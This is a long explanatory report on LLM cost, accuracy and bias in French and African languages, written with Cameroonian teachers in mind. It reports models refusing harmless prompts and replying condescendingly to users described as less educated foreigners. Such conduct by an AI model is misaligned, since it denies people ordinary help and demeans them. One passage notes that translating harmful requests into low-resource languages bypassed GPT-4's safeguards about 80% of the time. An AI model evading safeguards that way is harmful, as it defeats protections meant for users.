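Suppose a teacher's exchange with a chatbot in English uses 1,000 input tokens, including the earlier conversation, and 500 output tokens. Somide lists prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the OpenAI tokeniser. The English exchange then costs (1,000 × 2.50 + 500 × 10) ÷ 1,000,000, or $0.0075. The other columns use the English token count multiplied by Serval's ratios for the same tokeniser. The table assumes that the model writes 50 tokens a second and can take 128,000 tokens of text into account at once (its context window).

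| | English | French | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens relative to English | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| Price of 1,000 exchanges | $7.50 | $10.20 | $12.15 |
| Time to write one answer | 10.0 seconds | 13.6 seconds | 16.2 seconds |
| Room in memory, as tokens of equivalent English text | 128,000 | about 94,000 | about 79,000 |

For a single teacher, the extra cost of using French is only about a quarter of a US cent per exchange. Teachers who use Meta AI on WhatsApp do not pay by the token. The company or training programme behind a tool pays, and the cost affects users indirectly if it leads to shorter answers, tighter limits or a decision not to offer a language. In 2024, a thousand answers from the WhatsApp chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone cost about $0.30, and a 36% surcharge for French would have added about 11 cents.

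Long conversations widen the gap, because many tools send the whole history back to the model with every new message. Serval simulated a conversation that grows by the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens per turn, with 41% more tokens in French. A 128,000-token memory filled up at turn 19 in French and turn 26 in English. Google charges twice as much per input token for Gemini 3.1 Pro once a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. The French conversation passed that threshold at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41, so from turn 29 to turn 40 each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one. A tool that loads a whole textbook or curriculum into each request could reach such lengths, though few teachers would by asking questions.

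The token ratio between languages does not show which company is cheaper. According to *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), Anthropic says the tokeniser in Claude Opus 4.7 and later models produces about 30% more tokens than earlier Claude models for the same text. In Serval's test, the latest Claude tokeniser needed about 84,000 tokens for the English sentences, while Mistral's needed 71,000 for the French ones. A school programme should therefore compare what each company charges to process the same document, not the price per token. Buyers in Africa also face a currency risk, whichever language they use, because companies charge in dollars. By Somide's figures, a bill for the same dollar amount cost 51% more in Nigerian naira in June 2026 than in January 2024.

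### Whether more tokens mean worse answers

Splitting words into many pieces (tokens) could also make a language harder for a model to learn. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared tokens per word with scores on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages, using ten models and five school and university subjects. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, languages that needed more tokens per word tended to have lower scores. The link was statistically significant in 24 combinations, and in 12 after a correction for running so many tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a score 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower.

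Somide found no such link with GPT-4o across 15 African languages (a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one). This conflicts less than it seems to with the results from Lundin and colleagues, whose correlations for GPT-4o alone were between −0.29 and −0.50, none of them significant after the correction. With 15 languages, a correlation must reach about ±0.51 to be significant, so Somide's test could easily have missed an effect of the size Lundin and colleagues found.

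Neither study shows that tokenisation causes poor answers. Languages with little training text tend to get both more tokens per word and lower scores, and Lundin and colleagues say that they cannot separate the two. The amount of training text probably matters more than tokenisation, because Wolof needs relatively few tokens for an African language, yet GPT-4o scored lower in it than in any other language that Somide compared. Somide's evidence doesn't support the conclusion that developers can switch to a cheaper tokeniser without losing quality, because it compares languages within one model, and a developer who wants a different tokeniser normally has to use a different model.

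Tokenisation makes a language model slower and more expensive to use in French than in English, and it increases memory use, but there is little sign that it lowers the quality of the output. It also makes models more expensive to use in African languages, where it may worsen the quality problems caused by scarce training text.

### Whether models pass through English when they answer in French

An LLM processes text in dozens of layers. Each layer transforms long lists of numbers, called representations, and the last layer determines which token is likely to come next. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) examines whether the representations in the middle layers are closer to English even when the question and answer are in French, German, Dutch or Mandarin. The study covers four openly available models: Aya-23-35B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Gemma-2-27B.

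Their main method, the logit lens, applies the model's final decoding step to an earlier layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. They gave Llama the beginning of a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly, *Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'*, and it continued with *eau*, and later *lac* and *soleil*. In the middle layers the closest words were the English "water", "lake" and "sun", and the French words appeared only in the layers near the end. Grammatical words such as *du* and *le* did not go through English.

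Schut and colleagues then had each model write 720 sentences and checked, for every word, whether its English equivalent appeared in the earlier layers. In French, it did for 57% of words with Llama and 63% with Mixtral. Across languages, English equivalents appeared least often in Aya, which its developers trained on 23 languages, and most often in Gemma, which was trained mainly on English. Some of the French results are ambiguous because French and English share many spellings. If a model writes *train* or *animal*, the lens cannot show which language the word was in.

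In a second experiment, the researchers changed the models' representations directly. They calculated the difference between a model's representations of two ideas, such as love and hate, and added it while the model was writing to steer the text towards one of them. They tested a range of topics and counted a success when the model used the target word in a coherent sentence. Differences calculated from English examples generally steered French sentences better than those calculated from French examples. If the models stored ideas in a form that belonged to no particular language, the two should have worked about equally well.

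Both results also have a weaker interpretation. The models may use a shared space of concepts that lies closest to English only because most of the training text was English. A push calculated from English might also work better because a model represents English more precisely, not because it goes through English to reach French. An earlier study of single-word answers pointed to a language-neutral space. Schut and colleagues' own tests of facts, such as the capital of Canada, suggest that the languages share a good deal. The models stored the same fact in similar layers whatever the language, and the researchers could blend the English and Dutch versions without much loss of accuracy.

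If a model can express in French what it learned mostly from English, French speakers benefit from far more than the 4.4% of web pages in their own language. But the model may choose an idea through its nearest English word and lose a distinction that matters locally. *Collège*, for example, means lower secondary school in French, while "college" usually means something else in English. A model that blurred the two could give a teacher advice in fluent French for the wrong age group. The experiments by Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it, because they did not measure how good the answers were.

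A model that knows a language poorly may fail to use its English-centred knowledge when answering in that language. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 4,900 matching sentence openings in English and Swahili, such as "A [member of a group] tends to…". In both models, fewer than half of the pairs led to endings with a similar meaning (44.6% for GPT-5.2 and 43.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash). So even if a model draws on the same core of ideas in both languages, it may not give the same answer in both. The exact percentages are less reliable, because Google Translate produced the Swahili prompts, with some errors, and the researchers did not check how often two English wordings of the same prompt would also lead to different endings.

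### Later training in English

A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and on human feedback. In one common method, people compare several answers to the same question, a second program learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer trains the model to give answers that this program scores highly. This training affects whether the model follows instructions, how it explains things, and which requests it refuses.

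Zhang and colleagues say that companies do most of this work, and most of the testing for harmful answers, in English, but they give no figures for the mix of languages. Datasets on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI data and models, give a rough indication. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, English-only datasets account for 57.4% of the total volume and 79.4% of all downloads, while French-only datasets account for 0.4% and 0.2%. Many other datasets combine several languages. The figures also cover data for every stage of training, not just feedback.

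Refusals give more direct evidence. In the same experiment, GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the 4,900 prompts in English and none in Swahili, although none of the sentence openings asked for anything harmful. Of these refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity, and the model refused 17.8% of English prompts about a "Black person". The most likely explanation is that training taught the model to react to certain English words, and that this did not carry over to their Swahili equivalents. Gemini refused no prompts in either language, so this difference between languages is not inevitable.

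In this case the Swahili users were better off, since the English refusals were unnecessary. The same gap is dangerous when a request is harmful. In a 2023 study cited by Zhang and colleagues, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards nearly 80% of the time. A teacher who uses a home language may therefore get an assistant that follows instructions less reliably and has weaker safeguards against harmful answers, even if developers found enough text to teach it the language.

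Zhang and colleagues did not test French. The effect is probably smaller in French, because companies have many paying customers in French-speaking countries and can easily hire people to judge French answers. But if those people live mostly in France or Canada, they may reward explanations that suit a classroom in Lyon or Montreal and overlook a term or an examination that would be wrong in Yaoundé.

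## How large the gap is between English, French and African languages

The best current models answer test questions almost as well in French as in English, and nearly as well in Swahili and Yoruba. The gap is much larger for smaller and cheaper models, especially in African languages. Most of these tests require a model to pick the right answer from a list, which is easier than writing an explanation that a teacher could use.

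### How researchers measure the gap

Many comparisons start from an English test called MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers, on school, university and professional subjects. Translators put the questions into other languages, and a model's accuracy in each language is the share of questions it gets right. Professional translators produced OpenAI's version, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. Another version, Global-MMLU, covers 42.

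The relative score is a model's accuracy in one language divided by its accuracy in English. A model that gets 90% of questions right in English and 81% in Swahili has a relative score of 90% in Swahili. The score makes it easy to compare languages within one model, but it doesn't show how accurate the model is. A model that gets half the questions right in both languages has a relative score of 100%.

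### Current Claude models in French, Swahili and Yoruba

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, gives relative scores on Global-MMLU for the company's four current models, of which Claude Fable 5.2 is the most capable and Claude Haiku 5.5 is the smallest. The table shows four of the 14 languages that Anthropic compares with English.

| Model | French | Arabic | Swahili | Yoruba |
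|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 97.7% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

French does about as well as Spanish, Portuguese or Italian on all four models. It trails English by 0.4% on Fable 5.2 and 2.3% on Haiku 5.5, while Yoruba trails English by 1.5% and 13% on the same two models.

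The differences for Fable 5.2 are too small to interpret with confidence. If the model gets 93% of 14,000 questions right, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 ÷ 14,000), or about 0.4 percentage points, roughly the size of its French shortfall. Anthropic also left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer. These made up as much as 1.7% of the questions for each score, which is more than the model's shortfall in Yoruba. If the model failed to answer hard questions more often in Yoruba than in English, the real gap would be larger than the table shows.

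### From relative scores to wrong answers

Users notice mistakes, so a relative score of 87% may be a bigger loss for them than it looks. If a model's English accuracy is A and its relative score in another language is r, its error rate in that language is 1 − A × r. Anthropic does not give A on this page, so the next table assumes 88% for Haiku 5.5 and 93% for Fable 5.2.

| Wrong answers per 100 questions | Haiku 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
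|---|---|---|
| English | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| French | 14.0 | 7.4 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 7.7 |
| Yoruba | 23.4 | 8.4 |

On these assumptions, Haiku 5.5 makes nearly twice as many mistakes in Yoruba as in English. The ratio would be 1.7 if Haiku 5.5 got 85% right in English, and 2.5 if it got 92% right, because the same relative drop in score multiplies a model's errors more when its English score is higher.

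A French speaker using a small model would get better answers by switching to a stronger model than by switching to English. Haiku 5.5 makes two more mistakes per hundred questions in French than it does in English, and almost seven more than Fable 5.2 makes in French.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI and Google have published less about their recent models. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a family of models from July 2026, lists no results by language. Google DeepMind presents its Gemini 4 models with results on 17 tests, ranging from coding to cybersecurity, none of which is multilingual.

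Google's earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 92.6% across the 14 languages of MMMLU, against 91.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.6% for GPT-5.2, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). Each language counts equally, so a model could lose 14 points in Yoruba and its average would fall by only one. The averages show that all three models are strong in most of the languages, but a Yoruba speaker cannot tell from them which model to choose.

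The *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first for both Swahili and Yoruba in mid-2026. The ranking doesn't show how large the gap with English is, because the best model in Yoruba may still perform worse in Yoruba than in English.

### How model size and thinking time widen the gap

OpenAI's most detailed figures come from its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models, one large and one small, that anyone can download and run. Like most recent models, they can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call thinking or reasoning, and the user can set the level of effort. The table gives accuracy, with the relative score in brackets.

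| Model and thinking effort | English | French | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, high effort | 90.0% | 84.6% (94%) | 72.3% (80%) | 62.4% (69%) |
| Large, low effort | 85.9% | 79.6% (93%) | 59.9% (70%) | 49.7% (58%) |
| Small, high effort | 85.3% | 80.2% (94%) | 60.7% (71%) | 50.1% (59%) |
| Small, low effort | 80.4% | 73.2% (91%) | 46.2% (57%) | 38.4% (48%) |

Going from the large model at high effort to the small one at low effort lowers accuracy by 9.6 points in English and 11.4 in French, but by 26.1 in Swahili and 24.0 in Yoruba. The cheaper setting therefore reduces accuracy more than twice as much for speakers of the two African languages as for English and French speakers. Scores relative to English are approximate, because the English figures come from the original MMLU and OpenAI may have read the answers slightly differently. This does not affect the drops within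 each language.

Extra thinking helped African languages most. Moving from low to high effort added 4 to 5 points in English, 5 to 7 in French and 12 to 15 in Swahili and Yoruba. Thinking also raised the overall Global-MMLU score of an open model from Switzerland by eight points (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026).

Anthropic ran all its models at the highest effort setting, so its table shows them at their best. At lower settings, which give quicker answers, the gap may be wider than in the table for Swahili or Yoruba, and perhaps slightly wider for French. Anthropic's page has no scores at those settings.

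High effort is also slow and expensive. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, OpenAI's small model used more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per problem on average. At 50 tokens a second, that would take almost seven minutes, and at $10 per million tokens it would cost 20 cents. A question about teaching fractions needs far fewer tokens, but a company that offers free answers still has good reason to limit reasoning.

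Small models have improved since 2025. Haiku 5.5 reaches 87% of its English score in Yoruba, while OpenAI's large open model reached 69%. The figures come from different versions of the translated test and different settings, but the difference is large enough that most of it is probably real progress.

The smallest models are still far behind the largest. In Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 family of open models, the largest averages 88.4% on MMMLU, and the smallest, designed for phones and similar devices, averages 67.4%. A model that runs on the phone would suit the teachers in Bertoua, who lost lessons when the signal was weak. But Google reports only averages, and if Gemma 4 behaves like OpenAI's open models, the languages it handles less well account for most of that 21-point gap.

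### What a multiple-choice test leaves out

A model that guesses at random on a four-option question will be right about a quarter of the time. If it can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest at random, its score is k + (1 − k) ÷ 4, so k = (score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75. For OpenAI's small open model at low effort, this gives an estimated k of 74% in English, 64% in French, 28% in Swahili and 18% in Yoruba. The model's Yoruba score was 48% of its English score, but its k in Yoruba was only about a quarter of its k in English. The lower estimate is closer to what a user would experience, because someone who types an open question into a chatbot doesn't give it four answers to choose from.

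The questions also come from American exams and study materials, and some concern American history or law, even in translation. A high score in French shows that a model can answer an American exam in French, but not that it knows what pupils need for the Certificat d'études primaires in Cameroon. The translations are also in correct, standard French, while many real messages contain spelling mistakes or words from other languages.

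Models may have seen some of the questions in training. The English test and its answers have been public for years, and companies seldom publish a full account of their training text. If a model has memorised English questions, its English score is too high. This could raise or lower the relative score, because the model might also recognise a memorised question in translation.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tables each include only two languages native to sub-Saharan Africa, Swahili and Yoruba. The results probably don't carry over to languages such as Wolof or Ewe, which have much less web text.

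### Understanding a language and writing it

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025), a test made for African languages, combines 22 sets of test questions covering 64 of them. Its 15 tasks include sorting news by topic, solving school maths problems, summarising articles and translating. The full test cost about $2,500 to run on each commercial model, so the team also made AfroBench-Lite, a shorter version with seven tasks in 14 African languages and English. They have since extended AfroBench to later models.

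The results are for models that companies have since replaced. The table gives the AfroBench-Lite scores that Azime and colleagues report for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The last column is the average score for African languages divided by the English score.

| Task | English | African languages, average | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 | 96% |
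| Sorting texts by topic | 89.7 | 84.8 | 95% |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 88% |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 71.4 | 60.2 | 84% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 88.5 | 67.5 | 76% |
| School maths problems | 82.4 | 59.9 | 73% |
| Translation | 73.1 | 47.3 | 65% |
| All seven tasks | 81.0 | 67.0 | 83% |

GPT-4.1 could usually identify the topic of a message in an African language, almost as well as in English. It did much worse at reasoning in the language, and worst at writing it. A chatbot could therefore recognise that a teacher is asking in Wolof about a maths lesson but reply in Wolof that is hard to follow.

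The 65% is a rough indication at best. The score measures how many letters and words a translation shares with a reference translation, so 47.3 does not mean that 47.3% of sentences were right. Ojo and colleagues warn that such measures sometimes agree poorly with human judges, and say they used one because better measures do not cover enough African languages. The English score must also come from a different kind of translation, presumably from French into English, since there is no English-to-English translation.

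Changes in these figures over time can also be misleading. GPT-4o averaged 85.1 in English and 66.0 in African languages, a gap of 19 points. With its successor, GPT-4.1, the gap narrowed to 14 points, mostly because the English average fell. The African average rose by only one point. On the knowledge questions, the English score fell from 88.0 to 71.4. A drop that large more likely comes from the wording of the prompts or from software that misread some answers than from lost knowledge.

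Ojo and colleagues show what the lower scores can mean in practice. They asked GPT-4o in Yoruba how many flowers Ryan has after planting two a day for 15 days if five do not grow. The model answered 30, without subtracting the five. When they included eight solved problems in Yoruba before the question, it worked through the steps and answered 25.

In another task, models had to restore missing accents and tone marks in languages including Ghomálá', from western Cameroon. Gemini 1.5 Pro got most of the marks wrong in a Ghomálá' sentence, but after seeing five examples it got nearly all of them right. So a model can do better in a small language than its first answer suggests, but few teachers would know to give it examples, or have any to hand.

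Sometimes a model doesn't answer in the user's language. Azime and colleagues wrote to GPT-4o in many languages and used software to check which language it replied in. It reliably answered French, Portuguese and Swahili messages in the same language. With Fon, Southern Sotho, Swati, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara, it often switched to English or failed to give a proper answer. Such software makes more mistakes with smaller languages, so a few of these failures may not be real. A reply in English may still help an Anglophone teacher, but someone who reads only French can't use it.

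A newer translation study, *M-GATE* (2026), tested recent models on difficult sentences in languages with few digital resources. The table compares two of its African languages with Maltese.

| Model | Maltese | Tigrinya | Kinyarwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (high effort) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

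Scores in Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia and Eritrea, rose greatly between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but scores in Kinyarwanda did not, so newer models don't improve equally in every African language. Every model scores far higher in Maltese, into which the European Union translates its laws, than in Kinyarwanda, although Maltese has about half a million speakers and Kinyarwanda more than ten million. These scores have no English equivalent, so they cannot be expressed relative to English.

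Kinyarwanda also shows the difference between understanding and writing. Azime and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 sorted Kinyarwanda texts by topic about as well as English ones. A company that tested only this task could wrongly conclude that its model was ready for Rwanda.

### Languages without a score

Most African languages have no test of this kind. *AfroBench* includes 64 languages, but about 60% appear in fewer than five of its datasets, so their results depend on a handful of tasks. According to *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026), broad tests that don't rely on machine translation exist for fewer than 30 languages worldwide.

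Azime and colleagues grouped African languages by how ready they are for safety testing. They placed 58 languages in the three higher groups, nearly all because FLORES-200, a widely used set of translated sentences, includes them. The Cameroonian languages Ewondo, Duala, Bassaa and Bulu are not among the 58, so a developer who wanted to offer a chatbot in Ewondo would have no standard score to start from.

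In *IrokoBench* (2024), an earlier test of 16 African languages, models did worst in Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof. Each of these has less than 50 million characters of text in a large web collection. Many Cameroonian languages probably have even less, which suggests that models would do poorly in them too.

For languages that lack other tests, a translation test could partly show how well a model works. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* compared 14 openly available models on nine tests and found that models that translated a language well also tended to do well on other tasks in it. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the correlation was about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. FLORES-200 tests translation with about a thousand sentences per language, which a team could translate into Ewondo far more easily than a full exam of 14,000 questions. Translation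 scores are a less certain guide for a language that differs a lot from those in the study.

### What free and paying users get

Companies reserve some of their strongest models for paying users. Google DeepMind, for example, offered Gemini 4 Argon to subscribers of its Google AI Pro and Ultra plans. Free users usually get a smaller model, less thinking time or a limited number of messages with a better model. Results from OpenAI's open models suggest that such limits hurt French speakers slightly more than English speakers, and Yoruba speakers much more. A free plan with the same limits for everyone is therefore worth less to people who write in an African language.

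Meta AI was the most popular AI tool among the teachers in Bertoua, but none of the company results above cover it, so its language gap is hard to judge. The closest evidence is for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, five months before the pilot, and used in its assistant. On AfroBench-Lite, Azime and colleagues report that Llama 4 got 97.6% of the school maths problems right in English and 65.0% on average in African languages. Its English score on the knowledge questions was 11.2%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the scoring software probably failed to read many of its answers. For the same reason, its overall averages, 61.4 in English and 49.7 in African languages, are unreliable.

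A Llama 4 score is also weak evidence of how well Meta AI answers a teacher now, because companies change the model behind an assistant without users having to do anything. AfroBench-Lite has no French scores. The most direct test would be to send the same questions in English and French to Meta AI through WhatsApp, from a phone in Cameroon, and have teachers mark the answers without knowing which language each was originally written in. Doing the same with the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini would show how much the choice of free tool matters.

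Whether a better model is affordable depends on how people buy it. Companies often set subscription prices country by country, so the American price is a poor guide to what a teacher in Yaoundé would pay. She would also need a means of payment that the company accepts, such as a card. A training programme can instead pay by the token. At the prices used earlier for an OpenAI model, 1,000 exchanges in French cost $10.20, so a teacher's ten questions a day would cost about $3 a month. If the model also wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the monthly cost would rise to about $9. A hypothetical subscription at $20 a month would be cheaper only for a teacher who asked more than about 22 such questions a day.

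## How tools treat second-language writing and African accents

The tests that compare models in English and French use carefully edited questions. A teacher in Douala may write French with Cameroonian expressions or English she learned at school, or she may prefer to speak into her phone. A chatbot can misinterpret her message, speech software can transcribe it incorrectly, and software meant to detect AI-written text can label her own work as machine-generated. Researchers have studied these problems mainly in English, and only some studies include African users.

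### When users tell a chatbot who they are

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether models answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. They put a short biography before each multiple-choice question and compared the answers with those the models gave to the question alone. One biography describes Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling and writes broken English. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, each answered 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions.

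The table shows the share of science questions each model got right in one of these comparisons. The two biographies for each country had the same hobbies and very similar wording, and differed only in education.

| Biography before the question | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
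| American, little schooling | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, little schooling | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude Opus's score fell 26 points with the less educated Iranian's biography but only four with the less educated American's. With another set of biographies, its score for less educated Iranians fell less, to about 80%, so the size of the effect depends on the wording. GPT-4's score hardly changed. Llama scored lower with every biography, even the educated American's, so the extra text itself probably caused the drop.

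Part of Claude's drop came from refusals. Across both sets of questions, it refused 10.9% of questions that came after a biography of a less educated foreigner, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography. When Poole-Dayan and her co-authors read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users. Some replies imitated broken English, and one told a villager that the question seemed outside his life experience.

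None of the biographies describes an African user, and the researchers acknowledge that the ones they generated may be caricatures. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking about science. But many chatbots now store facts about their users, and a teacher might mention her village school to get lessons that suit it. If an answer seems oddly simple or the chatbot refuses, she can switch off the memory feature and ask again in a new conversation without mentioning the school.

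The models are more than two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current ones. The closest later evidence is from 2025. *No for Some, Yes for Others* gave models personas from different social groups and counted how often the models refused harmless requests. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona. Newer model families generally refused less than older ones, but Google's Gemma models became worse. The results for Claude Opus are therefore weak evidence about today's Claude models, and newer models may still have the problem.

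### What the writing itself changes

In most conversations, the model has only the user's message and no biography describing the user directly. Non-native writing alone seems to have a smaller effect than a biography does.

*Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on more than 12,000 prompts, which 124 native and non-native English speakers wrote for ten kinds of task. The writers saw each task and its intended answer, then wrote a prompt to get that answer. On tasks with one correct answer, no model's accuracy differed by more than about a percentage point between the two groups. GPT-4o got 94% right with native speakers' prompts and 93% with non-native speakers' prompts. The gap was two points when the researchers compared people who had learned English from native speakers in countries such as the United States and Britain with everyone else.

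In another task, the writers composed a food review to match a given rating, and the models had to guess the rating. GPT-4o did better with non-native speakers' reviews (84% against 77%). It often read native speakers' reviews as more positive than the writers intended. On tasks that required longer texts, the models also did slightly better on average with non-native speakers' prompts, though the results varied by task.

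Telling a model that the writer was not a native speaker had a much larger effect. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet this about non-native speakers, its accuracy on their prompts fell from 87% to 63%. Its accuracy on native speakers' prompts was also 63% when the researchers wrongly told it the same about them, so the label caused the drop, not the writers' English. Accuracy fell partly because Sonnet answered some questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian, although the instruction only mentioned a non-native speaker. The label had little effect on GPT-4o.

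The small gaps in this study may not apply to many African users. Most of the writers rated their own English at C1 or C2, the two highest levels on the European scale. The researchers also removed prompts from people who had misunderstood the task, which is reasonable in a controlled experiment but excludes some of the cases where weak English would do the most harm.

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) covered lower levels of English and newer models. It used real requests that people had written to chatbots in Chinese, mostly for help with writing. An LLM translated each request into English at four levels of skill in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and spelling and punctuation. Thirty-four openly available models answered the same 5,000 prompts, and another LLM scored the answers from 1 to 5.

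Each step up in one of these skills raised the answer's score by 0.04 to 0.14 points, while a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. If every step has the same effect, going from the lowest to the highest level in one skill would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. The upper figure is about what a user would gain from a model a hundred times larger. Content mattered most, along with spelling and punctuation.

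The models tended to match the prompt's vocabulary and organisation, though they did not copy its spelling mistakes. A teacher whose prompt for a formal letter is simply worded and loosely organised may therefore get a letter with the same weaknesses. Naming the style she wants might prevent this, but Zhou and colleagues did not test that.

These estimates are rough. The weak English came from an LLM, not from learners, and the automatic scores agreed only moderately with those of two human judges (a correlation of 0.55). "Content" also measures how fully a prompt develops its ideas, so a native speaker's vague request would score low too. All the requests were originally in Chinese, so the results may not carry over to someone whose first language is Ewondo or Wolof.

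### Nigerian and Kenyan English

Many Nigerians and Kenyans have spoken English since childhood, in forms that differ from American and British English. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested ten varieties of English, including Nigerian and Kenyan English. They sent GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each variety and checked whether its replies kept the variety's typical features, such as the missing "a" in "All I wish you is happy stay". The replies kept 78% of the features of American English and 72% of those of British English, but only 13% of the Nigerian and 10% of the Kenyan ones.

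Replying in standard English need not be a problem in itself, since many people prefer it. The spelling may matter more in schools. Among the Kenyan letters, 34% had recognisably British spelling and 4% American, and in the replies the proportions were almost exactly reversed. In Cameroon's British-style Anglophone schools, a teacher might have to correct the spelling in an AI-generated worksheet before using it.

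Speakers of each variety then rated 879 replies on five-point scales. The table compares the average ratings of GPT-3.5's replies for the eight other varieties with those for American and British English.

| Quality of the reply | Difference from American and British English |
|---|---|
| Demeaning content | 25% higher |
| Stereotyping | 19% higher |
| Condescension | 15% higher |
| Understanding of the message | 9% lower |
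| Naturalness | 8% lower |
| Respect | 10% higher |

These percentages compare average ratings, so they do not mean that 25% of replies were demeaning. Ratings for respect did not follow the general pattern, perhaps because raters find standard English more respectful. Raters found replies to Nigerian English among the most stereotyping, but about as natural as replies to American and British English. One Nigerian rater was glad that ChatGPT responded "like people like me", and another felt "like I was being stereotyped a bit".

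Fleisig and colleagues also asked the models to imitate the writer's style. GPT-4 was rated 10% higher than GPT-3.5 for understanding the messages, but its replies to messages in the eight varieties were 14% more stereotyped. A chatbot that tries to sound Nigerian can therefore please a user less than one that writes plain English.

Some of the gap may also come from the type of text, because the Nigerian and Kenyan messages were personal letters, while the American and British ones were posts on Reddit, a discussion site. The survey platform was not available in Nigeria or Kenya, so the raters for those varieties lived elsewhere, mostly in Europe and North America. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with current models.

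### Cameroon Pidgin, Camfranglais and African French

No published study appears to have tested a current chatbot with the same questions in standard French and Cameroonian French, or in standard English and Cameroon Pidgin. The available tests each cover part of the problem.

*CamSpokenNLI* (Ebika, 2026) is the first test of this kind for Cameroon Pidgin and Camfranglais. It has 114 pairs of sentences in each language, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, from the Camfranglais sentence *la light est off à Molyko depuis deux jours* (the power has been off for two days in Molyko, a neighbourhood of Buea), it follows that Molyko has no electricity.

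Ebika trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older model that sorts text into categories instead of chatting, on part of the data. The model got 44.7% right in Pidgin and 46.2% in Camfranglais, against 33.3% for guessing and 61.1% for English translations of the same sentences. A version that saw only the second sentence of each pair did about as well in both varieties. The wording of that sentence may have given clues to the answer, so the scores do not show that the model understood either variety. They are even weaker evidence about ChatGPT or Meta AI, which the test did not include.

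*NaijaFacts* (2026) tests eight newer models on questions about Nigeria in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Mistral Large 3 answered 17% correctly in English, 14% in Pidgin, 7% in Hausa and 2% each in Igbo and Yoruba. The other leading models also did worse in Pidgin than in English, and worse still in the three indigenous languages. Models could do worse in Cameroon Pidgin than in Nigerian Pidgin, because Cameroon Pidgin borrows more from French and Cameroonian languages and its grammar differs. A Cameroonian might ask "How you di do?" where a Nigerian would say "How you dey?"

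When a message mixes languages, it may matter which language is inserted into which. *Lost in the Mix* (2025) reports tests in which an LLM inserted words from one language into questions in another. English words in a non-English text often helped models understand it, especially when the models were weak in the main language, while foreign words in an English text made them do worse. A French message with some English words might therefore cause fewer problems than an English message with some Ewondo words, but that would need testing with real messages from Cameroonians.

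The nearest test of regional French comes from Quebec. In *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025), none of eight models specially adapted to French was among the best at understanding Quebec idioms, and four did worse than random guessing on at least one test. Their developers had trained them mainly on text from France or on English text machine-translated into standard French. Models trained this way would probably also struggle with expressions from Douala. But idioms are a particularly hard part of any regional language, and a question about fractions, for example, may contain none.

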